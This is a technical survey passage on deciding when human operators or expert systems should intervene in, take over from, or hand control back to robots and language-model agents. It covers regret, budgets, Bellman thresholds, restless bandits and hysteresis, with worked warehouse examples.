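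Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let h be the history of an episode so far, and let g(h) be a summary of it, such as a risk score or a list of features. The summary is *sufficient* if some rule that uses only g(h) chooses a best option with probability 1. When the only options are to continue or intervene, g(h) has to separate the histories with a positive advantage (after costs) from those with a negative one. Where the advantage is zero, either choice is fine. A sufficient summary therefore does not need to include the size of the advantage or the agent's chance of success.

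If the summary is not sufficient, even the best rule based on it loses some return. Zhang and colleagues call this the *abstraction loss*:

Gap(g) = E[ maxₐ Qₐ(h) ] − E[ maxₐ E[ Qₐ(h) | g(h) ] ]

Qₐ(h) is the expected return from option a, with costs included. The first term is the value of choosing the best option for each history. The second is the value of choosing the option with the highest average return across all histories that share a summary. The loss is never negative, because a rule based on the full history can always make the same choices as one based on the summary. It is zero exactly when the summary is sufficient.

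Suppose that half of the aisles with an 80% risk are blocked and half contain a box. An operator who can tell them apart earns 0 in the blocked aisles and 6.5 in the others, or 3.25 on average. An operator who knows only the risk has to treat them all alike:

- Stopping earns 0.
- Taking over earns (−16 + 6.5) / 2 = −4.75.
- Letting the robot continue earns −14.

The best choice is to stop, and the abstraction loss is 3.25 per aisle. The operator already knows the risk exactly, so a more accurate estimate would not reduce this loss.

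Zhang and colleagues prove that recalibrating a risk score cannot improve a threshold rule if the designer is free to choose the cut-off. Engineers often recalibrate a score to improve it, so that an agent with a score of 0.8 fails 80% of the time. Suppose the recalibration T is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of scores, and let t be the original cut-off. Then g(h) > t exactly when T(g(h)) > T(t), so the recalibrated score with cut-off T(t) triggers an intervention for the same histories as the original score with cut-off t. Every threshold rule on one score therefore matches a threshold rule on the other, and the best rule on each is equally good. The argument also covers rules with several cut-offs, as long as the options stay in the same order.

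Zhang and colleagues checked this on ALFWorld. Recalibration cut the average error in an agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret of the resulting rule stayed at 0.318. Another method, which gave some different histories the same score, raised the regret of a failure score from 0.358 to 0.462.

Recalibration matters when the cut-off stays fixed. Vasudev and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.6, and recalibration reduced one model's intervention rate by 71% and another's by 3%. It also matters for rules that use the probability in a calculation, such as stopping the robot when its risk exceeds one third.

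### Prefix branching

To measure the advantage of an intervention, researchers need to know what would have happened both with and without it, but an ordinary record of an episode shows only one of these outcomes. Zhang and colleagues get around this with *prefix branching*, which works in environments that they can replay. They record an episode, pick a point in it and repeat the same actions up to that point, keeping the replay only if it matches the original at every step. From there, they run separate branches in which the agent continues, an expert takes over, or the episode ends. They train a controller on the resulting returns. In use, the controller receives only the history so far and does not try out any branches.

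Each branch is a single run, so luck can affect which option looks best. When Zhang and colleagues ran the branches five times from 72 points in ALFWorld, the best option changed at 4.2% of them. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it changed at 8.3%. Most of these changes were at points where the options had similar returns. Liu and colleagues, who also try every option from a saved state, point out that a controller learning from single runs can come to prefer an option that usually does slightly better but occasionally does so much worse that its expected return is lower.

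Replaying an episode also gives the agent another chance to succeed by itself. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this with a placebo. It replaces one action in a failed run and lets the same agent continue five times, then repeats the process with the agent's original action as the placebo. The replacement's advantage is its success rate minus the placebo's, in percentage points.

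In the live test, a supervising model watched a simulated office task and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect, for a 5-point penalty. It had no information about whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models at repairing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. When a run is known to have failed, the supervisor only has to find the error, but during a run it also has to judge whether there is one.

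### Training on the results of interventions

Zhang and colleagues used prefix branching to test whether a monitor should learn to predict failure or the results of intervening. Their ALFWorld agents were small language models, and the intervener was the simulator's planner, which took over and tried to finish the task. They used the rewards and charges from their handoff formula, so quitting was worth 0. In the main comparison, every version of the monitor used the same 26 features of the history, the same learning method and a rule with two cut-offs, and the versions differed only in what they learned to predict. The researchers measured regret against the option that turned out best at each point.

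| What the monitor predicts | Regret, main test | Regret, points throughout the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Return if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the expert | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Return if the expert takes over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Returns with and without the expert | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the return after a takeover instead of predicting failure reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The branches also show why failure was a poor target. When the failure score was above 0.7, calling the expert was the best choice 46% of the time, and quitting was the best choice 48% of the time.

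A monitor trained on the advantage itself did worse than one trained on the expert's return because the controller could also quit. In the warehouse, a takeover has an advantage of 0 in both the clear and the blocked aisle, but the robot should continue in the clear one and stop in the blocked one, so the advantage alone cannot separate the two cases. A controller with three options needs to compare all their returns. The version that predicted both the agent's and the expert's returns (the last row, which needed a different decision rule) had the lowest regret in the main test.

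The expert's return worked well as a single target partly because the expert was very capable. If even the expert was likely to fail, the task was probably beyond saving, so a low return was a good reason to quit. Zhang and colleagues also tested an expert that acted for only two or three steps, after which the episode ended. In these tests, which had only six runs each, every single-number target based on the intervention did worse on average than predicting failure, and only the version with both returns did better.

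The next comparison of the two approaches used 300 new tasks and replaced the planner with GPT-5.4, a stronger language model. A controller that acted on failure risk handed over 48% of episodes and succeeded in 37%. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% and succeeded in 45%. It also did better than handing over every episode, which succeeded in 40%.

The overall return is less impressive, rising from −0.146 to 0.020. An agent that quit after one step would have scored −0.010, so by this measure the better controller did only slightly better than quitting immediately. The researchers also did not determine how much of the improvement came from handing over at better moments and how much from quitting at better moments.

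None of these interveners was a person. The planner was an ideal expert, and neither it nor GPT-5.4 gets tired or distracted. A human operator might achieve less after taking over and might misjudge when a takeover would help. The experiments are good evidence about what a monitor should learn to predict, but they do not show how much human supervision would help.

The gains were also much smaller on other tasks. Compared with acting on failure risk, the controller reduced regret by 0.396 in ALFWorld and by 0.076 in ScienceWorld. It reduced regret by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts. The HotpotQA result could be due to chance. On these last two benchmarks, the intervention was to have the same model answer again using a calculation or a search, so there may have been little to gain from timing it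 well.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the second answer with one that was always correct. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, while the gain on HotpotQA barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.052. This suggests that the weak intervention limited the gain on GSM8K. But a perfect intervener also makes q, the probability of a wrong answer if the agent continues, sufficient for deciding when to intervene. A correct answer was worth 1, a wrong one −0.5, and an intervention subtracted 0.1. Intervening was therefore always worth 0.9, while continuing was worth (1 − q) − 0.5q = 1 − 1.5q. The best rule is to intervene whenever q exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. Any remaining gain must come from estimating q better or using it better.

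### How many false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study simulated robot arms whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers ran 128,340 branches from saved points in 1,562 episodes to see whether the robot could still complete its task.

Whether a failure was recoverable depended on the intervention. Of 66 failed episodes examined for one policy, 14 had a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if the policy simply continued. The number rose to 34 if the robot could also run a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, sometimes released the object, and pulled back. But for a version of the policy with more noise in its movements, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 out of 51 to 43.

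They also worked out when it pays to stop a robot and start again. One reset costs 1 unit, and each step of movement costs c. A failed attempt always ends in a reset, so an alarm during a failing attempt only saves the time that the robot would have wasted:

saving per detected failure = c · (T_fail − t_fail)

T_fail is the length of a failed attempt, and t_fail is the time of the alarm. An alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded causes an unnecessary reset and a new attempt. If C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without any monitoring, then

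loss per false alarm = 1 + C − c · (T_success − t_false)

The last part is the time the robot no longer needs to finish the interrupted attempt. Let q be the share of attempts that fail, k the share of failures that the monitor detects, and f the share of successful attempts that it interrupts. The monitor breaks even when its total savings equal its total losses:

q · k · saving = (1 − q) · f · loss

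Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = (q · k · saving) / ((1 − q) · loss)

In the main test, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor was a simple one that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. It detected 87.9% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. The researchers set the cost of a typical successful attempt, which took 97 steps, to one tenth of a reset. A detected failure therefore saved 0.1/97 × 87 = 0.09 resets, while a false alarm cost about 1.24. One false alarm wiped out the savings from almost 14 detected failures, and the break-even rate was

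f* = (0.137 × 0.879 × 0.09) / (0.863 × 1.24) ≈ 1%

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor raised the cost of each completed task by 0.0835 resets compared with never intervening. Across the two main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before it became worse than never intervening.

Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor clearly cost less than never intervening in any of 15 cost comparisons. One reason for the difference is that every failure in the study was a timeout. Failed episodes were therefore always the longest, so a score that only counted steps could identify them perfectly once they were over.

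One monitor reduced costs when the researchers weakened a policy so that 34% of attempts failed, so these results do not mean that robots should run without monitors. Sending alarms to the recovery routine instead of resetting the robot cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this did not clearly make any monitor worthwhile in the main tests.

The cost model also leaves out damage, counting only the time and the reset that a failed attempt wastes. Suppose that each failure also caused damage, and that every alarm came early enough to prevent it. With the figures from the main test, the progress monitor would be worth using if the damage from each failure were equivalent to more than about 0.6 resets.

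## Threshold rules and limited budgets

When every intervention has the same cost, the best rule compares that cost with the intervention advantage. This follows from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can come next. Let c be the cost of an intervention. In each state the operator can leave the agent alone or step in, so

V(s) = max{ Q(s, continue), Q(s, intervene) − c }

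Each Q is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′:

Q(s, continue) = E[ r + γV(s′) ], if the agent's action takes effect

Q(s, intervene) = E[ r + γV(s′) ], if the operator's action takes effect

The operator should therefore intervene exactly when

Q(s, intervene) − Q(s, continue) > c

V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so both returns assume that the operator will keep using the best rule later, which can change the decision. Suppose the robot is at the junction and about to take the direct route into a crowded aisle. If nobody intervenes again, steering it onto the detour raises its expected return from 4 to 6.7, an advantage of 2.7, which is more than the cost. But the operator could also wait and take over in the crowded aisle, which is worth 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. Compared with that plan, the detour gains only 0.2, which is less than the cost,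 so the operator should leave the robot alone at the junction. A gate that ignores later interventions tends to intervene too early in cases like this one.

### Replacing the cost with a cap

A company may not know what an intervention costs but may know how many its operators can make. Let J(g) be the expected return under gate g, before any charge for interventions, and let N(g) be the expected number of interventions. The problem is then to

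maximise J(g) subject to N(g) ≤ B

The standard method is to form the Lagrangian, which turns the cap into a charge:

L(g, λ) = J(g) − λ(N(g) − B), with λ ≥ 0

The term λB is the same for every gate, so for a fixed λ the best gate maximises J(g) − λN(g). This is the earlier problem with λ as the cost per intervention, so the operator should intervene when the advantage exceeds λ. The multiplier λ is roughly the extra return the company would gain if its operators had time for one more intervention. If they already have time for every useful intervention, λ is zero.

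The two forms agree whenever some price leads to exactly B interventions. Suppose gate g* is the best one at price λ and N(g*) = B. Then any other gate g satisfies

J(g) − λN(g) ≤ J(g*) − λB

and so J(g) ≤ J(g*) − λ(B − N(g)). If g respects the cap, the last term is not negative, so g cannot earn more than g*.

Sometimes no price leads to exactly B interventions. Suppose the warehouse also has narrow aisles, where the robot succeeds half the time and the operator 90% of the time. A crossing is worth −5 if the robot drives and 7 if the operator does, so a takeover gains 12, compared with 4.5 in a crowded aisle. Suppose also that 10% of aisles are narrow, 10% are crowded and the rest are clear, and that the operator can take over in at most 15% of all aisles. At any price between 4.5 and 12, the threshold rule takes over only in the narrow aisles, or 10%. At any positive price below 4.5, it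 takes over in both the narrow and crowded aisles, or 20%.

At a price of exactly 4.5, both choices are equally good in a crowded aisle, so the gate can choose at random there. The best gate under the cap takes over in every narrow aisle and in each crowded aisle with probability one half. It gains 0.10 × 12 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 1.425 per aisle, compared with 1.2 for a gate that helps only in narrow aisles. With a single cap, randomising in one kind of state is enough. The operator could instead help in every second crowded aisle, but then the gate would have to store whether the operator helped in the last one.

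A cap on the average number of interventions still lets the operator exceed B in some runs. If the limit has to hold in every run, the state must include the number of interventions left. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Soft and hard limits in two video games

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* compares both kinds of limit in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros., where a software copilot overrides a simulated human pilot.

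Under the hard limit, the copilot observes the state of the game, the pilot's chosen action and the remaining budget b. Each override reduces b by 1. Once b reaches zero, the pilot's action always takes effect, and the copilot receives a penalty if it still tries to override.

For the soft limit, the copilot pays λ for every override. The designer can fix λ or let the program adjust it after each step:

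λ ← λ − α(c′ − I)

Here c′ is the target rate, I is 1 if the copilot has just overridden the pilot and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10%, each override raises the penalty per override by 0.9α, and each step without one lowers it by 0.1α. The penalty therefore stays level only if the copilot overrides the pilot on one step in ten on average. The researchers did not discount this objective, because discounting would penalize late overrides less than early ones.

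The fixed penalty gave the best results. In Super Mario Bros., the copilot came close to the best possible return while overriding 21% of the pilot's actions. However, the designer has to understand the game's rewards well enough to choose the penalty. The hard limit worked about as well as an earlier method for three of the four Lunar Lander pilots, but it did very badly with a "laggy" pilot that usually repeated its previous action. That pilot took many more steps to finish, so a fixed number of overrides covered a smaller share of the game.

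The self-adjusting penalty needed no such tuning, but it did not keep interventions within low targets. With targets between 0 and 20%, the copilot still tended to override often and earn high returns. In theory, the penalty should keep rising while the copilot exceeds its target. Training probably ended before the penalty was high enough, since the method makes only one small adjustment per step instead of solving the problem exactly. A designer who uses a soft limit should therefore measure the actual intervention rate, and one who wants very few overrides is safer with a hard limit.

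### Spending a fixed number of overrides

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, calculate the best way to spend K overrides over T periods. They model caseworkers who can depart from a standing rule for assigning housing, so the rule takes the place of the agent and the caseworker is the operator. In each period, the operator sees the gain Δ from an override, which is zero if the rule has already made the best choice. Let W(τ, k) be the total gain to expect from k overrides when τ periods remain. Then

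W(τ, k) = E[ max{ W(τ − 1, k), Δ + W(τ − 1, k − 1) } ]

and W is zero when no periods or no overrides remain. The first option inside the brackets is to save the override, and the second is to use it. The operator should use it when

Δ ≥ W(τ − 1, k) − W(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of saving one override, which is the extra gain expected later from having k overrides instead of k − 1. Like λ, it acts as a penalty on each intervention, but it changes with the remaining time and budget.

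Suppose the warehouse operator has one override and the robot has two aisles to cross. The first is crowded, so a takeover there gains 4.5. The second is equally likely to be narrow, where a takeover gains 12, or clear, where it gains nothing. Saving the override for the second aisle has an expected gain of 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the operator should let the robot cross the crowded aisle alone. This is the right decision even though the override goes unused half the time. The operator should use the override in the first aisle only if the chance that the second aisle is narrow is below 4.5/12, or 37.5%.

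With more aisles, the equation gives a schedule of thresholds. The table uses the earlier warehouse, where each aisle is narrow with probability 0.1, crowded with probability 0.1 and otherwise clear.

| Aisles still to come after this one | Value of saving the only override left | Value of saving one of two overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.03 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 4.87 | 1.49 |
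| 5 | 5.58 | 2.13 |

An operator with one override left should use it in a crowded aisle if three or fewer aisles remain, and otherwise save it for a narrow one. An operator with two left should use one in a crowded aisle in all five cases. A fixed threshold would therefore be too low early in the run or too high near the end.

Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the rate at which the best rule uses overrides does not depend on the units of the gains. If every gain doubles, every threshold doubles too, and the operator makes the same decisions. This partly answers the objection that attention and collisions have no common unit, because an operator with a fixed number of overrides only has to compare gains with one another. But someone still has to decide how many overrides to allow, which requires weighing attention against collisions without a common unit.

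The shape of the distribution of gains does matter. The operator should save overrides if a few cases bring enormous gains, but waiting achieves little if gains are all fairly similar. With one override and two periods, the chance of using the override in the first period was 33% for a lighter-tailed distribution, 28% for a heavier-tailed one from the same family, and 0.6% for an extremely heavy-tailed one.

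Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The records contain no written default rule, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict placements from 34 features of each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

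Overrides shifted towards whichever service had recently gained free places. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of a caseworker downgrading a household from predicted transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade from shelter to transitional housing were about 10% higher, but this result was only marginally significant. Both results match the model, in which a free place lowers the cost of an override and therefore the threshold. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, which would fit an operator who faces fairly similar gains and uses overrides early.

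This is weak evidence that caseworkers follow the optimal rule. Nobody observed the gains or an explicit budget, and some of the "overrides" may be mistakes by the decision tree. Almost any theory in which scarcity affects decisions would predict the response to free places. The Monday effect could come from cases that built up over the weekend, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge.

### Overriding a chess player

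The housing model assumes that an override today doesn't affect the gains available tomorrow. This assumption fails in chess, where every move changes the rest of the game. Narayanan and colleagues studied an AI that may override a human chess player on at most a fraction B of moves.

If the AI can override only once, the human makes all the later moves. The advantage of replacing the human's move with move a is therefore exactly

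Δ(s, a) = Q_human(s, a) − V_human(s)

where both terms assume that the human plays the rest of the game. The best replacement is the move with the highest Q_human. It may differ from the choice of a perfect player, because a sacrifice that requires ten precise follow-up moves is of little use to a beginner. If the AI knew in advance how the whole game would go, it would intervene at the position with the largest Δ. During a real game, it has to compare the current Δ with the value of saving the override, just like the operator in the two-aisle example. Mathematicians call this an *optimal stopping* problem.

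With several overrides, Δ is no longer exact. The sacrifice may be a good choice if the AI can also supply the difficult moves that follow it. Its value then depends on when the AI will intervene again, and the best time to intervene depends in turn on the values of moves. To avoid this circularity, Narayanan and colleagues keep using Q_human and V_human, as if each override were the last, and have the AI intervene whenever the largest Δ passes a threshold. A higher threshold leads to fewer interventions. This approximation should work well when overrides are rare, because the game then stays close to what the human would have played alone.

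The researchers estimated the two functions by training a neural network on 256 million positions from online games, with the player's rating as one of its inputs. They compared their method, Valuemax, with Stockfish, a very strong chess program that assumes perfect play afterwards. In simulated games with one override at a random position, Valuemax won more often than Stockfish at every rating. The difference was more than 2 percentage points for beginners rated 800 and about 0.3 percentage points for strong players rated 2400.

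With repeated overrides, Valuemax did better than Stockfish for 800-rated players until the AI was making about half of the moves. For 2400-rated players, it did better only until the AI was making about 5% of them. When the AI makes most of the moves, the assumption that a human will continue the game is wrong, and Stockfish's assumption of perfect play is closer to the truth.

These simulations are biased towards Valuemax, because the same network chose its moves and played the part of the human, so the study also included 600 games with 20 real players. Each game started just after the human's usual move, a Stockfish move or a Valuemax move. Valuemax led to significantly more wins than either alternative for players rated below 2000, and its lead over Stockfish was more than 35 percentage points in the lowest-rated group. For players rated 2000 to 2400, it did no better than Stockfish,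 although the network had predicted a lead of at least 20 points.

The researchers had picked positions with large predicted differences, so a typical override would gain much less. The experiment supports the choice of replacement, at least for weaker players. It did not test the choice of when to override, since the AI never had to decide whether to use its override now or save it.

### Training the agent along with the gate

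So far, the policy that the gate overrides has been fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) trains the agent's policy and the gate together. For each state, the method estimates the total future cost if the human or the agent acts next, including a cost for giving either one control. The gate usually chooses the option with the lower estimate, but sometimes chooses at random during training. The agent's policy learns only from states in which the gate gives it control, so it can specialise in situations that the human handles badly.

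Tests of this approach used a simulated three-lane road and a simulated human. When the human could not recognise cars and the machine could not recognise grass, the trained pair had lower costs than either driver alone, and the machine drove about 45% of the time. In another test, the machine could recognise everything, but each step under its control added a cost of 1. The machine then drove about 25% of the time, mostly in dangerous situations. The added cost therefore worked like the price λ, but applied to machine control instead of human control.

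In a third test, the human was set to overlook cars briefly after taking control. The jointly trained machine learned to keep control when a handover would have been dangerous, while a gate paired with a fixed machine policy did worse. So an agent trained to drive alone is not necessarily the best one to supervise. The experiments do not show how large the benefit would be with real drivers.

### A price for each request for help

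Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, apply a budget to language-model agents that can call for help at any step. Success is worth 1 and each request costs r. The value of a state is then S − rM, where S is the chance of success and M is the expected number of requests from that point on. The agent should ask for help when

extra chance of success > r × extra requests

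The number of extra requests includes any change in later requests. If one request now prevents two later, it reduces the total and is worth making even if it does not raise the chance of success.

To find r, Min and colleagues first record what happens with and without help at randomly chosen steps. They then calculate the best policy for a trial value of r, check how many requests for help it would make, and adjust r until that number fits the budget. Each calculation takes minutes and needs no new calls for help. Finally, they train a language model to imitate the resulting decisions.

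They tested the method on simulated household tasks with ambiguous instructions. The help came from a better-trained model that chose the next action.

| Rule for requesting help | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30% |
| When failure looks likely | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| At random | 2.9 | 50% |
| Price per request, medium | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Price per request, low | 2.2 | 60% |
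| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

The rule based on failure risk did badly because control kept switching between the helper and the original agent. Help brought the risk below the cut-off, the original agent resumed, and the risk soon rose again. The priced rule avoids this because it accounts for what happens after the helper leaves.

The test used only 40 tasks, so the difference between the medium and the low price is a single task. The budget was also less reliable than the success rates suggest, since at the low price the agent made 2.2 requests per task and the calculation had predicted 1.1. A company that pays a person for each request would also need a hard limit on requests.

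### One operator and many agents

When an operator supervises a fleet of robots, help is limited at every moment, because helping one robot means leaving the others alone. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models K delivery robots and M operators, each of whom can help one robot at a time. Each robot moves through a series of waypoints and sometimes gets stuck, and then cannot continue without help. Operators can also help robots that are still moving.

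In principle, the Bellman equation can solve this problem too, but the state has to describe the whole fleet. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, so 25 robots have 15²⁵ combinations, or more than 10²⁹. Dahiya and colleagues instead treat the fleet as a *restless bandit*. In a standard bandit problem, a player chooses among slot machines, and each machine changes only when the player uses it. The robots are restless because they keep moving and getting stuck while the operator is busy elsewhere.

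If operators only had to respect the limit of M on average over time, the Lagrangian would again include a penalty λ for each step of help, and the problem would split into a separate one for each robot, small enough to solve. The *Whittle index* of a robot in a given state is the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. At each step, the operators help up to M robots, choosing those with the highest positive indices.

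The index can give a different order from the plain advantage. Suppose one stuck robot loses 4 units of reward per step until an operator frees it, which takes one step. Another loses 5 per step and takes four steps to free. If helping carries no penalty and is always possible later, delaying it by one step only keeps the robot stuck for one more step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the advantage of helping immediately is about 4.0 for the quick repair and 4.8 for the slow one, so a rule based on advantage starts with the slow repair.

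The index also reflects how long each repair occupies the operator. Leaving the first robot stuck forever would cost 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400, while repairing it costs 4 + λ, so its index is 396. The second robot's index is only about 122 because its longer repair incurs λ four times. Without discounting, starting with the first robot costs 1 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 29 in total, while starting with the second costs 4 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 40.

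The index makes sense only if raising the penalty for helping never makes it worthwhile to help a robot in a state where it wasn't worthwhile before. This property is called *indexability*, and Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions for checking it one robot and one state at a time. It always holds if the operator can drive a stuck robot straight to its next waypoint. If the operator first has to reset the robot, it holds when faults are not too frequent and resets are likely enough to work.

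Even when the problem is indexable, the rule is not always optimal, because the limit on operators applies at every step, not just on average. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, its cost stayed within a factor of 1.13 of the optimum. In larger fleets of up to 25 robots, it did better than ranking by plain advantage, looking one or two steps ahead, or helping robots that were stuck. The computation needed to choose which robots to help grows linearly with the number of robots, and adding a robot does not change the indices of the others. But the method requires known probabilities of success and failure, and it assumes that operators are identical and can switch between robots without penalty.

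*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies fleets of robots whose shared policy also learns from the operators' corrections. It ranks robots by a priority score and sets a minimum time for each intervention so that operators do not keep switching between robots. Its method gives priority to robots that are stuck, then those for which the policy's choice of action is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that operators can spend their time on demonstrations.

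They measure success by the *return on human effort*:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where N is the number of robots. This ratio can favour too little help. Suppose one unit of human time leads to 10 successful tasks and two units lead to 14. Leaving out the constant M/N, the ratio falls from 10/2 = 5 to 14/3 ≈ 4.7. But if a unit of time costs as much as two successes are worth, the net benefit rises from 8 to 10. The ratio is useful for comparing methods that use similar amounts of human time, but it cannot determine how much time to use.

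In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. The supervisors were trained programs that could always choose a suitable response. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it, and giving priority to stuck robots led to more resets than the other methods did. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard for the robots to manage alone, so they usually dropped the cube again after a reset.

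The method was also tested on four real robot arms, with two people helping them push a block to a target. It still performed better than the alternatives, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy that learns from these choices becomes uncertain about which push to make, and the operators then spend time on robots that do not need help.

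## When to take over and when to hand back

In the warehouse, every takeover so far has lasted one step and cost 2. Part of that cost comes from changing control, because the operator has to set other work aside, pick up the controls and understand what is happening. Suppose each handover, in either direction, costs 0.75 and each step of human control costs 0.5. A one-step takeover still costs 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2, but a second step in a row adds only 0.5. The best decision in an aisle therefore depends on whether the operator was already driving in the previous one.

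Suppose the operator has just driven through a crowded aisle and can see n clear aisles followed by another crowded one. The robot drives just as well as the operator in clear aisles, so keeping control through them gains nothing and costs 0.5n. Handing control back and taking it again costs 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The operator should therefore keep control if there are one or two clear aisles and hand back at once if there are four or more. With three, the two plans cost the same.

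### Two thresholds

To put this into the Bellman equation, the state has to include who drove last. Let k be the cost of a handover. Let Q_operator(s) and Q_agent(s) be the expected returns if the operator or the agent drives the next step, after subtracting the charge for human control but not the cost of a handover at this step. Then

V(s, agent drove last) = max{ Q_agent(s), Q_operator(s) − k }

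V(s, operator drove last) = max{ Q_agent(s) − k, Q_operator(s) }

The operator's lead is D(s) = Q_operator(s) − Q_agent(s). If each switch costs k, the operator should take over when D is above k and hand back when D is below −k. In between, whoever has control should keep it. If taking over and handing back have different costs, the thresholds are the cost of a takeover and minus the cost of a handback, so the gap between them is the sum of the two costs. Control engineers call this use of two thresholds *hysteresis*. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid constant switching.

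The lead includes the value of the human already being in control at the next aisle. In the last clear aisle before a crowded one, human control costs 0.5 but avoids the 0.75 cost of taking over one step later, so the lead is 0.25. Each additional clear aisle in the table lowers the lead by 0.5.

| Clear aisles before the crowded one, counting this one | Operator's lead | If the robot drove last | If the operator drove last |
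|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Robot continues | Operator continues |
| 2 | −0.25 | Robot continues | Operator continues |
| 3 | −0.75 | Robot continues | Either choice is best |
| 4 | −1.25 | Robot continues | Operator hands back |

In the first two rows, the aisle is the same and both drivers are equally good in it, but the best choice is whichever driver already has control.

The new rule agrees with the old one for a crowded aisle followed by a long clear stretch. The operator's lead is 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.75 = 3.25, where the 0.75 accounts for the later handback. With the two subtracted terms fixed, the lead exceeds 0.75 exactly when the first term exceeds 2, and here that term is 4.5.

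An operator usually does not know how long a clear spell will last. If each aisle is crowded with probability q, the next crowded aisle is 1/q aisles away on average. The operator should therefore keep control if 0.5/q is below 1.5, which means q is above one third. If only one aisle in ten is crowded, the operator should hand back after every crowded aisle. The answer can change if crowded aisles come in clusters, because one crowded aisle is then more likely to be followed by another.

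Some systems allow only one handover, so an operator who takes over cannot hand back. A takeover in a crowded aisle followed by m clear aisles then costs 0.75 + 0.5(1 + m) and gains 4.5, so it is worth making only if m is 6 or less. In *Learning When to Stop* (2026), an agent trained to imitate an expert can hand over once to the expert, who finishes the episode. The paper uses *switched regret*, which is the cost of the whole episode, including the expert's part, minus the cost if the expert had acted throughout. An agent that hands over at the first step has a switched regret of zero, so the agent must also rarely hand over in the environment it was trained for.

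### A second threshold in robot training

Robotics researchers have also used two thresholds without deriving them from a cost. In the earlier method SafeDAgger, a classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount, β_H. The supervisor has control whenever the classifier predicts a larger difference, so control can pass back and forth every few steps. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps this rule for takeovers but returns control to the robot only when the difference falls below a lower threshold, β_R. While the supervisor is in control, the system measures the difference instead of predicting it, by comparing the supervisor's action with the one the robot proposes.

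Fewer, longer interventions reduce the burden on the supervisor. For example, if each change of control takes L time units, twenty actions take 20L + 20 time units when spread over ten takeovers and 4L + 20 when grouped into two.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger on average. On a real robot that manipulated fabric, it needed 60% fewer changes and had a 60% higher success rate than SafeDAgger. Some of the improvement may come from the random noise that LazyDAgger adds to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees more varied situations during training.

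In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger, which waits longer before a handback, switched control less often than SafeDAgger but required more supervisor actions. LazyDAgger is therefore better only if the latency L is large enough, and Hoque and colleagues report the break-even value for each experiment. A designer who knew L could choose the thresholds β_H and β_R to suit it, but would have no direct way to convert a handover cost into them, because they are thresholds on how much two actions differ, and two very different actions can have the same return.

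### Learning who should drive

All the warehouse calculations assume that someone knows how well the operator and the robot drive. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns this while assigning control. It is the latest version of the paper by Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues on the switching model, with a new title and different regret bounds.

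The switching policy can choose from a team of any number of people and machines. If d is the controller at a given step and d_prev is the controller at the step before, that step costs

c_c(d) + c_x(d, d_prev) + c_e(s, a)

The three terms are the control, switching and environment costs from the earlier version, and the total cost is their sum over an episode of L steps. In the warehouse, the control cost c_c is 0.5 for the operator and 0 for the robot, and the switching cost c_x is 0.75 whenever control passes from one to the other.

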